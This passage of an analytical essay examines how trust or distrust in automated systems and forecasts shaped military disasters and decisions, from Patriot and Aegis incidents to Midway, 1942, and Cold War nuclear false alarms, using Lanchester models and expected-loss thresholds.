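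A British board of inquiry found that Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado's identification equipment did not respond to Patriot's signal, probably because of a fault. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

The crew could have asked who had launched this missile, since aircraft normally carry such weapons and Iraq's air force was not flying. But the board found that Patriot crews had trained against general threats, with little practice in dealing with Iraq's actual forces or recognising false alarms. Waiting would also have put the crew's own lives at risk.

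CSET shows how the Army had encouraged this trust. Official guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, and critics said training relied on "rote drills". In some of the incidents, a person confirmed the engagement. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed a series of human and machine failures, including displays and operating rules that did not suit the mission.

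Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War added to crews' trust in it in 2003, but nobody had properly established how well it performed in that war. CSET describes its performance as a consistent success, but in 1992 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the strongest evidence supported a successful hit in only about 9% of engagements. Others may have succeeded too, since good data were lacking.

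Patriot crews also encountered far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles, although the Army had prepared them for a war with many missiles. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties and nine ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, or one for about every 20,500 sorties, but those two made up 18% of its 11 engagements. If Patriot had engaged 900 missiles and still shot down two friendly aircraft, the share would have been about 0.2%.

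### Why Aegis crews worked differently

The Navy's Aegis system does much the same job at sea as Patriot. It can also identify targets and fire automatically, and its modes closely match Patriot's, but the Navy gives people more of the work. CSET reports that several trained sailors help to identify each radar contact, and can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A Navy training manual warns that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft may be faulty, and tells crews to send aircraft to look at an unidentified contact if there is time.

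CSET concludes that organisations can build automation bias into their rules, and the contrast suggests that crews learn how far to rely on a machine from their doctrine and training. But some of the difference may come from the job itself, because Patriot crews often face ballistic missiles, which leave very little time for a decision.

Distrust of the equipment does not always make a crew more cautious. Under the same Navy manual, a crew must assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and the contact has not identified itself correctly. The manual dates from 1991, after the Navy's worst accident with Aegis, so it is poor evidence of how the Navy trained its crews before the accident.

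### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. About seven minutes later, the ship shot the airliner down. Crew members had reported a military aircraft descending towards them.

CSET writes that Aegis worked correctly and identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing. The Navy's official investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports most of this account, but Aegis did not identify the aircraft as civilian. The ship's recorded data showed a steady climb and a transponder code of a kind that both civil and military aircraft use, so the crew still had to work out what the aircraft was.

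One operator reported a second code, which suggested an Iranian F-14 fighter. The recordings did not show the airliner sending this code, and the investigators thought the operator had probably picked it up from a military aircraft at the airport. The ship's large screens did not show altitude, so the crew had to read it as a changing number on smaller displays. Fogarty recommended making altitude easier to see.

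Some later analysts suspect that confusion over track numbers was another cause. The ships' linked computers had given the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for an American aircraft that was descending far away. Anyone who looked up the old number would have read the American aircraft's altitude instead of the airliner's.

The crew's expectations probably mattered most. Intelligence reports had warned of a possible attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit the USS Stark a year earlier. Fogarty concluded in his investigation that stress and expectation had led crew members to distort the data without realising it.

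The case is nearly the reverse of the Patriot case, because the crew would have avoided the disaster if they had accepted what Aegis had recorded. But it is not a clear example of algorithm aversion, since the crew did not reject advice from Aegis and seem to have believed it was showing them a descending fighter.

The captain of the USS Sides, a nearby frigate, was tracking the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat. However, he was not in a gun battle, and the aircraft was not heading for his ship.

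### Millennium Challenge 2002

People can also keep trusting a plan too much after a test shows that their trust is misplaced. In 2002 the US military spent $250 million on Millennium Challenge, an exercise that set a US force, Blue, against Red, a state resembling Iran. *What A War Game Already Told Us About Iran*, a strongly critical opinion article in Just Security, describes what happened.

Blue used an approach called effects-based operations, in which planners choose actions by forecasting how each will change an enemy's behaviour. It expected that destroying certain command posts would force Red to use communications that Blue could intercept. Red's commander, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper, sent couriers instead and used lights to signal to aircraft. After Blue issued an ultimatum, he struck first, using cruise missiles and speedboats full of explosives. They overwhelmed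 Blue's Aegis defences and sank 16 ships, which in a real war would have killed about 20,000 people.

The organisers refloated the ships. They then told Red to switch on its anti-aircraft radars so that Blue could target them, forbade it to shoot down incoming aircraft, and required it to reveal its units' locations on request. Van Riper stepped down and wrote that Blue's eventual success had been "preordained". The final report was still a draft three years later.

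Refloating the fleet was defensible in itself, because thousands of troops had other parts of the exercise to complete and would have learned little if it had ended at once. The sinking was also simulated, and small boats might do better in a simulation than at sea, so it does not prove that a real fleet would have been lost.

The restrictions on Red are harder to defend, at least if the exercise was supposed to test Blue's methods, because Blue's later success could not show that they worked against an enemy who was free to respond. Ignoring Blue's earlier loss would also make those methods look more reliable than they were. A sceptic on Blue's staff would have asked how Red might respond to an ultimatum, and could have moved the ships farther from the coast before sending it.

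### Israel in 1973 and 2023

Before the war of October 1973, Israeli military intelligence relied on a theory that Israelis later called "the Conception". According to this theory, Egypt would not go to war until it could counter Israel's air force and strike deep inside Israel, and Syria would not attack without Egypt. The theory worked much like a forecasting model that nobody had updated, although no machine was involved. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had decided to fight a limited war to force Israel to negotiate, and he did not need to match Israel's air force to do that.

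The official Agranat Commission blamed the Conception for the surprise, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Negative and the Print* (2026). Analysts had plenty of contrary evidence but found a harmless explanation for each sign. Soviet advisers were leaving, and Egypt was massing unusually large forces at the Suez Canal. King Hussein of Jordan had personally warned Israel, as had Ashraf Marwan, a well-placed Egyptian source.

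Explaining signs away one at a time can hide how strong they are together. Suppose analysts began with a 5% chance of war, and each of four signs was three times as likely to appear if war was coming as if it was not. One sign alone would raise the chance to about 14%, which is easy to dismiss. If the signs were independent, all four would raise it to about 81%. Some of them probably had a common cause, so the figure would be lower, but still far above 14%.

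A sceptic might have called up the reserves earlier. But officials were reluctant to mobilise again because Israel had spent millions doing so in April 1973 for a war that did not come.

Fifty years later, Israel combined a similar belief about an enemy with trust in technology. In 2021 it completed a barrier around Gaza that was about 65 kilometres long and cost more than $1 billion. The barrier had an underground wall with sensors, a high fence, cameras, radar and remotely operated guns. On 7 October 2023, attackers led by Hamas used drones to disable cameras, communications equipment and guns, and then broke through the fence. They killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages.

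The Israeli military's inquiry, presented in February 2025, found that commanders had believed Hamas did not want a full-scale war. An official who described the findings said planners had expected, at worst, an invasion from up to eight points on the border, but Hamas had more than 60 attack routes.

The barrier's separate parts probably made it look safer than it was. If cameras, radar and guns each had a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others, all three would fail together in about one in 1,000 attacks. But if they shared a communications link that an enemy had a 5% chance of destroying, the chance that all three would be useless would be at least 5%, or 50 times as high.

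This was only partly automation bias. The barrier allowed the army to guard the border with fewer soldiers, and screens showing no activity could reassure commanders far from the fence. But it was people who concluded that Hamas was deterred and who dismissed the warnings. Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas plan for a similar attack more than a year before, and soldiers who watched the cameras had reported unusual training near the fence. The night before the attack, Hamas fighters switched their phones to Israeli networks.

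Some sceptics therefore had the same information. If commanders had listened to them, they could have put more troops near the border that night, which would probably have saved many lives even if nobody had correctly forecast the attack.

### What a list of failures cannot prove

These cases show that misplaced trust in technology can contribute to disaster, but not how often it does or whether distrust would be safer. Suppose crews follow an automated system in 1,000 engagements, of which 20 go wrong, and override it in another 100, of which 10 go wrong. A list of the disasters would include twice as many from trust as from distrust, even though engagements went wrong 2% of the time when crews followed the system and 10% of the time when they overrode it.

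Hindsight also makes the sceptics look better than they were. After a disaster, investigators search for ignored warnings, and in a large organisation they usually find some. They don't hold inquiries into ignored warnings of attacks that never came. The same caution applies to other famous examples, including Cold War nuclear false alarms, the Soviet RYAN warning programme, Midway and the German offensive of 1942.

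A fair comparison must also include cases where trusting technology helped, such as Britain's air defence in 1940. The Royal Air Force (RAF) used coastal radar stations to detect approaching German aircraft, and its controllers sent up fighters based on those reports. A commander who refused to trust the radar would have needed constant patrols, which would have worn out the pilots. Keeping 12 fighters over one area for 15 hours of daylight, with each patrol lasting 90 minutes, would have taken 120 flights a day, whether or not the enemy came.

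The RAF checked its radar reports. Staff in a filter room compared reports from neighbouring stations before passing them on, and volunteer observers tracked the raids by eye once they crossed the coast. Controllers usually learned within the hour whether pilots had met the enemy, and so whether a report had been right.

Those habits came partly from an early failure. On 6 September 1939, three days into the war, the RAF mistook its own aircraft for a German raid. The fighters it sent to investigate then appeared on radar as more raiders. Spitfires shot down two Hurricanes, killing one of the pilots. No German aircraft were in the area. The RAF had most of a year to improve its procedures before the Battle of Britain.

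Radar detected only aircraft that were already in the air. It could show a formation crossing the Channel, but not where the formation was going. On 7 September 1940, when the Luftwaffe switched its main attack to London, British controllers had positioned many of their fighters to protect airfields and factories.

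## When does a trusted forecast lead a commander to split the force?

A commander may be tempted to split the force when a trusted forecast seems to show where the enemy is and how few troops each place needs. A divided force can take two objectives at once, but if the forecast is wrong, the enemy may defeat the parts one after the other. How sure the commander must be depends on what a successful split would gain and what a failed one would lose.

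British controllers in 1940 could redirect a fighter patrol by radio within minutes. An army that has marched in two directions for two days needs days to reunite, so it depends much more on the forecast being right.

### Lanchester's square law

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester devised a simple model of battle during the First World War that shows what dividing a force can cost. It assumes that every unit on both sides can fire at the enemy, and that each destroys enemy units at a steady rate. If *B* and *R* are the numbers of Blue and Red units, and *b* and *r* are their effectiveness, then

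d*B*/d*t* = −*rR* and d*R*/d*t* = −*bB*.

If we divide one equation by the other and integrate, we find that *bB*² − *rR*² stays constant throughout the battle (MacKay, 2005, *Lanchester combat models*). A side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers. Numbers matter so much because extra units destroy the enemy faster, which leaves fewer enemies to shoot back.

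Suppose Blue has 100 units and Red has 80 of equal quality. If both forces stay united, Blue wins with √(100² − 80²) = 60 units left. The same formula applies to the other cases.

| | Red united (80) | Red split (40 and 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Blue united (100) | Blue wins with 60 left | Blue beats each half in turn, with 82 left |
| Blue split (50 and 50) | Red beats each half in turn, with 37 left | Blue wins two separate battles, with 60 left in all |

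In the bottom left case, Red loses about 18 units against the first half of Blue's force and about 25 against the second. MacKay shows that dividing a force into *N* equal parts, which the enemy fights one at a time, divides its strength by *N*. Blue's strength therefore falls from 10,000 to 5,000, below Red's 6,400. Blue's units would have to be 28% more effective than Red's to match Red's strength.

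Blue wins with a united force even if it misjudges whether Red has split, but if Blue divides its force, it wins only if Red has split too.

Blue loses more units by splitting, even when the forecast is right. Against a divided Red, Blue keeps 60 units if it splits and 82 if it stays together. In return, the commander gains time or territory, for example by holding two towns at once or cutting off both halves of Red before either escapes.

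Concentrating the force does not protect against every bad forecast, because the commander still has to choose where to concentrate it. In the hypothetical case, sending the whole southern force north would unite the army but leave the south undefended.

### Exactly enough troops

Certainty about the enemy's position can also remove a plan's margin for error. In *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields*, Slavík and Švígler (2026) worked out how to distribute a force when the enemy's numbers on each battlefield are fixed and known. If the goal is to destroy as many enemy units as possible, and battles follow the square law, the best plan sends each battlefield, with at most one exception, either nothing or exactly enough to destroy the enemy there.

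For example, suppose a forecast says that Red has 50, 40 and 30 units in three places, and Blue has 100 units of equal quality. Blue's best plan is to send 50 units to the first place, 40 to the second and 10 to the third, which would destroy about 92 of Red's 120. But if Red actually has 55 units in the first place, five more than forecast, it destroys all 50 of Blue's units there and has about 23 left.

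Even if the count is right, Blue loses every unit it sends under this plan, because a force exactly large enough to destroy an equal enemy has no survivors. If the commander instead wants to keep as many of Blue's units alive as possible, Slavík and Švígler's results favour sending the whole force to one battlefield. A planning system that maximised enemy losses and treated forecast positions as facts could therefore recommend a split with no margin for error, even though the same forecast would support concentration if the goal were to preserve Blue's units.

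### How sure the commander must be

Whether to split can be worked out by scoring the possible results. Give 1 for the safe win with a united force, 1.5 for a split that works and −2 for a split that fails. If *p* is the chance that the forecast is right, splitting is better when

1.5*p* − 2(1 − *p*) > 1,

which means that *p* must be above 3/3.5, or about 86%.

If a system forecasts with 95% confidence that Red has divided, and such forecasts are right 95% of the time, splitting the force is worth 1.325 on average, compared with 1 for keeping it together. But if the forecasts are right only 80% of the time, splitting is worth 0.8, and a commander who trusts the system's stated confidence will split the force when it should stay together.

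A staff often doesn't know the system's true accuracy. If it thinks 95% and 80% are equally likely, it should use the average, 87.5%. Splitting the force is then worth about 1.06, barely better than keeping it united.

Red may also react. Suppose there really is a 95% chance that Red is divided now, but also a 15% chance that a divided Red will notice Blue's split and reunite in time to exploit it. The chance that the split works is then 0.95 × 0.85, or about 81%, which is too low.

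The distance between the two halves also matters. If they are close enough to reunite in half the cases where the forecast is wrong, and then win as a united force would, the average result of a wrong forecast improves from −2 to −0.5. The threshold drops to 75%, so a forecast that is right 80% of the time becomes good enough. If a failed split would instead lose the war, scoring −20, the threshold rises to about 98%.

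These scores are invented, and real commanders rarely write such numbers down. But anyone who splits a force because of a forecast implicitly judges its accuracy to be above some threshold.

### Midway

There is no well-known case of an AI forecast leading a commander to split a force, although an army might keep such a case secret. In two famous examples from 1942, commanders trusted estimates that people had made without a predictive machine.

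In June 1942, Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku set out to capture Midway, an American atoll in the Pacific, and to destroy the US carriers when they came to defend it. He sent four large carriers to Midway and two smaller ones to the Aleutian Islands off Alaska, and kept his battleships well behind. According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-006-1*, he spread his forces to deceive the Americans because he misjudged their intentions, which left his ships less able to support each other. He refused to consider that the Americans might have discovered his plan, but three of their carriers were already waiting northeast of Midway. American aircraft sank all four large carriers while his battleships were too far away to fight.

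The square law fits this battle poorly because carriers fight with a few large strikes, and the side that finds the enemy first has a great advantage. But because the Japanese fleet was dispersed, much of it could not help when the estimate proved wrong.

According to a popular story, the Japanese had a warning. During a war game aboard the battleship *Yamato* in May, the player commanding the American side sent bombers from Midway against the Japanese carriers. An umpire rolled dice and ruled that nine hits had sunk two of them. Rear Admiral Ugaki Matome, who was running the game, cut the hits to three, which saved one carrier. The other reappeared in a later game.

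Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021) gives two good reasons for caution about the story of Ugaki overruling the umpire. The only witness to describe the incident was Fuchida Mitsuo, a Japanese air commander who got other important facts about the battle wrong and falsely claimed to have attended Japan's surrender. If Ugaki did overrule the umpire, he may also have been right to. In the real battle, B-17s from Midway dropped dozens of bombs on the Japanese carriers and hit none. Dive bombers, mostly from the American carriers, did the damage.

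The Naval History and Heritage Command presents a stronger version of the story as fact, in which the player did exactly what the American commander, Admiral Chester Nimitz, later did. The land-based bombers in Fuchida's account do not fit that version. The story is therefore poor evidence that the Japanese rejected an accurate prediction. Historians have other reasons to think Japan's commanders were overconfident, including many commanders' belief that Americans lacked fighting spirit.

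Nimitz also trusted a forecast, but he used it to concentrate his force. Joseph Rochefort, a Navy codebreaker, had concluded that "AF", the target named in Japanese messages, was Midway. Officials in Washington scoffed, as Garnett recounts in *The American Guts and Grit That Sank Japan at Midway*, but Nimitz took the risk of trusting Rochefort and recalled his three carriers from the South Pacific.

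The Americans had tested part of the forecast. The base at Midway sent a false message saying it was short of fresh water, and Japanese intelligence then reported that AF was short of water, according to Air & Space's *The True Story of the Battle of Midway*. The test confirmed that AF, the target, was Midway, but it didn't confirm the date or size of the attack. Nimitz was still taking a risk, because the South Pacific would have had no American carriers if the Japanese had attacked there instead.

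### The German summer offensive of 1942

German planners intended to fight their 1942 offensive in southern Russia in stages. They would destroy the Soviet armies west of the River Don, take Stalingrad to protect their northern flank, and only then drive south into the Caucasus for its oil. But on 23 July, Hitler ordered his forces to attack Stalingrad and the Caucasus at the same time.

The order, translated in *Hitler's directive 45*, states that "only weak enemy forces" had escaped encirclement. Hitler also had contrary evidence, because the same order reports that the enemy was gathering more forces around Stalingrad and would probably defend the city "tenaciously".

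In July 1942, Hitler reportedly looked at a map and said "the Russian is finished". Robert Citino, a historian of the German army, says in the interview *Hitler and Operation Blue* that General Franz Halder, chief of the army's General Staff, argued against splitting the force and that Hitler screamed at him. Germany had captured about 3 million Soviet soldiers in 1941, but the First Panzer Army counted only 83,000 prisoners in its 200-mile advance that July. The low number could have meant that the Soviet forces had been destroyed, or that they had escaped.

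German intelligence had also badly underestimated Soviet strength before the offensive. It estimated 6,000 tanks and 7,800 guns, but the actual totals were 24,446 and 33,111, according to Citino's article on HistoryNet. The gap at the front may have been smaller. Soviet figures put just over 6,000 tanks with the fighting armies in late June, so the higher total probably includes reserves and tanks stationed elsewhere. But splitting the force based on an estimate that leaves out reserves is dangerous, because the enemy can use them against either half.

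The split left both army groups short of supplies almost at once. According to *Hitler's Grand Design*, a chapter of a US Army history, the two groups had to share the trucks from a single railhead, so anything sent to one left less for the other. Half of the Sixth Army's daily supplies went to the southern group, and by 28 July one of the Sixth Army's armoured corps was down to 100 artillery rounds per battery. The southern group's panzer divisions near Rostov were almost out of fuel.

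Hitler was confident that the enemy was beaten, so he divided his forces further. The same directive reduced a planned crossing from the Crimea and sent five of the Eleventh Army's seven German divisions north to attack Leningrad. On 31 July, he partly changed his mind and moved the Fourth Panzer Army's headquarters and three corps towards Stalingrad. This strengthened the Stalingrad advance by weakening the other half of the offensive, and it removed the force that had linked the two.

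In the south, Soviet troops kept retreating while the Soviet command built up forces around Stalingrad. In November, those forces surrounded the Sixth Army there. The Soviet command had concentrated against one part of a divided enemy, as Red does in the example.

Germany's desperate shortage of oil, which Hayward describes in *Too Little, Too Late*, also contributed to the split because it gave Hitler reason to want the Caucasus quickly. The mistaken estimate made it seem safe to go there before Stalingrad had fallen. Citino doubts that Germany had an army able to defeat the Soviet Union on one front, let alone two, so a united offensive might have failed as well.

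*Invasion!*, from another US Army history, traces the failure to an earlier assumption that the Soviet Union would use up its last reserves defending the oil fields. Hitler divided his army on the assumption that Soviet losses had left no forces fit for future fighting. About five weeks later, in late August, the German army's own intelligence branch concluded that such forces remained.

### How well the square law fits real battles

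One criticism of the square law is that it fits real battles poorly. MacKay reports weak results for Kursk in 1943 and the Ardennes in 1944, two of the battles with the most detailed records. He suspects that the battles with good records were often a series of small fights, whereas the model assumes one continuous battle in which everyone can fire at everyone else. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) adds that the equations determine the whole course of a battle from the forces' starting numbers and effectiveness, which may make them too rigid to describe real losses.

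How much splitting weakens Blue depends heavily on this assumption. When artillery fires into an area without aiming at particular targets, losses follow a linear law, under which a force's strength is proportional to its numbers instead of their square. A united Blue would then beat Red with 100 − 80 = 20 units left. If Blue split in half and Red stayed united, Red would have 30 units left after the first battle, and Blue's second half would beat them with 20 left, the same number as if Blue had stayed united.

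Some data even support dividing the force. MacKay cites an analysis of a range of battles which implies that strength grows with numbers raised to the power of about 0.7. On that figure, two halves fighting in turn would be stronger than the united force. But researchers have found very different exponents for different battles, and MacKay considers such fits of little use for predicting any particular battle.

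A commander therefore cannot use the square law to predict losses. The law is more useful as a warning about the situation where the enemy can bring its whole force against part of Blue's while the rest of Blue's force is too far away to help.

### Drones and dispersal

Drones may make it more dangerous to keep troops together. Zagorodnyuk (2026), a former Ukrainian defence minister, writes in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* that troops in Ukraine who gather in large numbers usually suffer losses before they meet the enemy's ground forces. Russian commanders have mostly replaced large attack formations with assault groups of a few soldiers each.

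Small groups dispersed in this way can be several kilometres apart and still support one another with drones and artillery, so dispersal does not always split the force. The square law depends on how many units can fire at the same enemy, not on how close together they are. Zagorodnyuk describes drones that strike 30 to 300 kilometres behind the front, so two forces two days' march apart might now be able to support each other within hours, at least with firepower.

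Dispersal may also carry risks. Small Wars Journal's *The Dispersion Paradox* (2026) notes that Russian casualties remained at about 1,200 a day in December 2025, by Ukraine's count, after Russian forces switched to groups of four to six. The article suggests that a company attacking together may be exposed for only 10 to 20 minutes, while a small group creeping forward may be exposed for two hours, with nobody near enough to help. If the company is exposed for 15 minutes, each soldier in the small group is exposed for eight times as long, and is safer only if dispersal cuts the risk per minute by more than seven-eighths.

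The article presents this as an unproven hypothesis, which is fair. Casualties could have stayed high because Ukraine had more drones or because Russia attacked more often, and nobody has published losses by group size.

Drones could make splitting the force worthwhile even if the forecast is no more accurate. Suppose they make massing troops dangerous enough to cut the value of a united win from 1 to 0.5, and long-range support raises the result of a failed split from −2 to 0. Splitting is then the better choice whenever the forecast has more than a one-in-three chance of being right. A forecast that is right 80% of the time, which was too weak to justify a split before, would now easily justify one.

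Drones also make it harder for Red to gather its whole force against half of Blue's without being seen and hit. But they show only where Red is now, and a commander whose troops must march for two days needs to know where Red will be when they arrive.

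## When does a trusted forecast lead to a pre-emptive attack?

A trusted forecast leads to a pre-emptive attack when leaders conclude from it that waiting is more dangerous than striking first. The probability of an enemy attack that would justify striking first depends on the harm each choice could bring, and leaders who treat a warning as certain may strike when the true probability is far too low. If the forecast is wrong, they start a war that the enemy may not have wanted, which is more serious than the battle a commander might lose by splitting a force on a wrong forecast.

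A pre-emptive attack responds to a threat expected within hours or days, while a preventive attack is meant to stop a more distant threat, such as a rival that may be much stronger in five years. Both depend on a forecast, but a government that fears a distant threat usually has time to learn more before it acts.

### The cost of striking and the cost of waiting

Suppose striking first costs a country *S* for certain, because it will then be at war. Waiting costs *L* if the enemy attacks and nothing if it does not. If *p* is the probability that the enemy will attack, waiting costs *p* × *L* on average, so striking first is cheaper when

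*p* > *S*/*L*.

Suppose striking first brings a loss *S* of 60, and waiting brings a loss *L* of 100 if the enemy attacks. Striking first then has the lower expected loss when the probability of attack is above 60%. If *S* is 80, this threshold rises to 80%, and a commander who accepts a 95% forecast of attack will strike. But if such forecasts come true only 70% of the time, the expected loss from waiting is 70, less than the 80 from striking, so the commander should have waited.

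Leaders can also change the expected losses. If moving aircraft to scattered airfields cuts *L* from 100 to 65, the threshold rises from 60% to about 92%. If *L* falls below 60, the country loses more by striking first than by waiting, even when the enemy is certain to attack. The rule includes only the country's own losses, so a strike can meet the threshold and still be wrong for other reasons.

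The rule needs a correction for preventive attacks, because waiting can bring new information. Suppose a government thinks there is a 70% chance that a rival will attack some years from now, which is above the 60% threshold. In one year it will know whether the rival intends to attack, but striking then would bring losses of 65 instead of 60. If the government waits, it will strike only if the rival does intend to attack, so its expected loss is 0.7 × 65, or 45.5, and it should wait. If it treats the forecast as certain, it will expect to lose 65 by waiting and will strike now. A year of intelligence work seldom settles such a question, but it may still reveal enough to make waiting worthwhile.

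### Fear of the other side's fear

The probability of an enemy attack can depend on what the enemy fears. The economist Thomas Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, analysed two sides that would both prefer peace but are each tempted to strike because the other might strike first. He described a "multiplier" effect, in which each side's fear of what the other fears raises a small initial probability of attack, and asked whether two rational players who understood their predicament could still fall victim to it.

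In a simple model with invented numbers, each government sees a 10% chance that the other will attack for reasons of its own, and adds 80% of the probability it thinks the other assigns to being attacked. Each side's estimate *p* then satisfies *p* = 0.10 + 0.8*p*, which gives 50%, still below the 60% threshold.

Suppose one government trusts a system that puts the initial chance at 15% instead of 10%. If the other government notices the first one's growing fear, their estimates settle at about 64% and 61%. Both are above the threshold, although only one side made a mistake, of just five percentage points. If each side added only half of the other's fear, the same mistake would leave both estimates below 30%. Real governments do not follow equations like these, but the multiplier is a reason to worry about small forecasting errors when both sides are already nervous.

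### What one alarm is worth

Suppose the enemy attacks in one period out of 1,000, and a warning system raises an alarm in 99% of the periods with an attack and 1% of the periods without one. Over 100,000 periods, the enemy will attack 100 times and the system will catch 99 of those attacks. It will also raise 999 false alarms in the 99,900 peaceful periods. Of the 1,098 alarms, 99 will be real, so the chance of an attack when an alarm sounds is about 9%.

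A leader who hears that the system is "99% accurate" may assume that the alarm is 99% likely to be right, when the actual chance is 9%. A leader who treats the system as infallible will take the alarm as certain. With the figures above, that leader will attack first, accepting a loss of 60 to avoid an average loss of 9.

A second alarm from an independent, equally accurate system raises the probability from 9% to 91%, well above the threshold. A second alarm based on the same data adds almost nothing, because it repeats the first system's mistakes. If half of the first system's false alarms have causes that also trigger the second system, the second alarm raises the probability only to about 16%. Two AI models that use the same intelligence reports may overlap at least this much.

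The base rate matters as much as the system's accuracy.

| How often the enemy attacks | Chance of attack after one alarm | After two independent alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 period in 20 | 84% | 99.8% |
| 1 period in 1,000 | 9% | 91% |
| 1 period in 100,000 | 0.1% | 9% |

The top row could describe a severe crisis. Under the 60% rule, a single alarm would then justify a strike, even though the equipment is no better than before. A false alarm is therefore much more dangerous in a crisis than in calm times, even if leaders interpret it correctly.

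### American alarms, 1978 to 1980

US officers had a great deal of practice with alarms that turned out to be harmless. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 147 conferences in 18 months, nearly two a week, in which command posts evaluated detections that might have threatened North America. Only four alarms led to the next stage, a "threat assessment conference" with more senior people, and one of them involved real Soviet missiles that were part of a training exercise. Nobody had ever convened the final stage, which would bring in the president.

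These alarms seemed to show missiles already in flight, so those who ordered a launch in response would have seen it as retaliation. But if the alarm was false, the launch would have been a nuclear first strike. The danger was growing because the US war plan had recently added an option to launch missiles while under attack. William Odom, a White House military aide, objected in 1979 that warning systems were "just not good enough" for this option, according to a memo published by the National Security Archive (2019).

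Odom had heard some of the alarms himself. On 3 October 1979, a West Coast radar indicated that a submarine had launched a missile that would land about 150 nautical miles off Oregon. In a memo written that day, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) called it "very chilling" to pick up the phone and hear NORAD, the joint US–Canadian warning command, repeat "we have high confidence in the system". He had four or five minutes left. The duty officer considered bringing in the defence secretary but decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

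Hart and Goldwater report that the radar had detected part of an old rocket falling out of orbit, not a missile. Odom could not tell from NORAD's "high confidence" whether it meant that the radar had detected a real object or that the object was a missile.

The absence of other alarms was also useful evidence in June 1978, when a radar called PARCS reported a threat. Odom (1978) explained in *Daily Report Item* that an attack was very unlikely from the start because satellites and other radars should have detected real missiles before PARCS, which was one of the last sensors in the warning sequence. NORAD found a computer error within seven minutes.

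### An alarm that looked like a real attack

The alarm of 9 November 1979 was more convincing because it came from a simulation of a Soviet attack. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) reports that software NORAD was testing sent the simulated data to its live displays, and that NORAD's commander later said nobody could reproduce the exact cause. The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to a later count by the National Security Archive. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board.

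The test data appeared for three minutes, and NORAD needed eight minutes to be confident that no attack was under way (Air Force Historical Foundation, *November 9, 1979*). Officers cancelled the alert because neither the satellites nor the radars showed any sign of an attack (PBS, *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*). Checking whether the alarm resembled a Soviet attack would not have exposed the mistake, because programmers had designed the simulation to resemble one.

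Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote that Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report 250 missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning President Carter when Odom called a third time to say other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates these calls to 9 November. But Gates heard the story from Brzezinski, and its numbers do not match the 1,400 missiles on the screens, so some details may be wrong.

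Low tension may also have helped. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says US–Soviet tensions were low enough for people to doubt the warning from the start. The National Security Archive describes relations as already strained that year. Both may be right, since relations can be strained without anyone expecting an imminent nuclear attack.

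### The chip that typed 2s

On 3 June 1980, at about 2:25 a.m., a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled US nuclear bombers, showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) uses several conflicting records to reconstruct what followed. Within about two minutes, the duty controller had ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The display cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. A display at the Pentagon later showed 200 submarine missiles. The alert lasted 33 minutes.

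A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false alarm. NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s.

Hart and Goldwater found that officers rejected the data within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different command posts had different numbers. The last two reasons depended on luck. If the chip had put the same plausible number on every display, three or four command posts would have appeared to confirm an attack, although they all received data through the same faulty equipment. Only the satellites and radars provided independent evidence.

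Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked, because people recognised the error and prevented anything irrevocable. They also defended the order to start the bombers' engines, which the *S*/*L* rule supports. If starting the engines does 1 unit of harm and losing the bombers on the ground does 100, the threshold is 1%, so an alarm with a 9% chance of being real would justify the order. An order to launch missiles would need a far higher probability.

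The 2023 reconstruction is more critical. Operators could see direct satellite and radar data that indicated no attack, yet they gave a lot of weight to a display of random numbers. On 6 June, NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault when the false numbers returned, and Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their aircraft again. It kept them on alert for 13 minutes after the command posts had ended their conference. The order was a minor step, but by then there was much less reason to believe the display.

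Starting engines may be riskier than it seems if the enemy is watching. Journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert, respond to it and set off a chain reaction. This would be Schelling's multiplier in practice. An official would not promise that it could not happen.

The Air Force changed its procedures afterwards. The duty officer at Strategic Air Command had been instructed to alert the bombers at any indication of an attack. Now, under most conditions, the officer first had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data. NORAD also stopped using the attack format for its test messages. But in 1985 Congress's auditors, the GAO, found that false events were still occurring.

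The political scientist Scott Sagan, as summarised by the National Security Archive, argues that the same alarms could have ended much worse if they had coincided with a serious dispute with Moscow or a Soviet missile test. The table above supports the first point, and the second is plausible because a missile test would have given the sensors a real launch to detect.

### The Soviet alarm of September 1983

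Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites signalled a missile launch from the United States, then four more, according to *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022). Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was in command of the warning bunker, told his superiors that the alarm was false.

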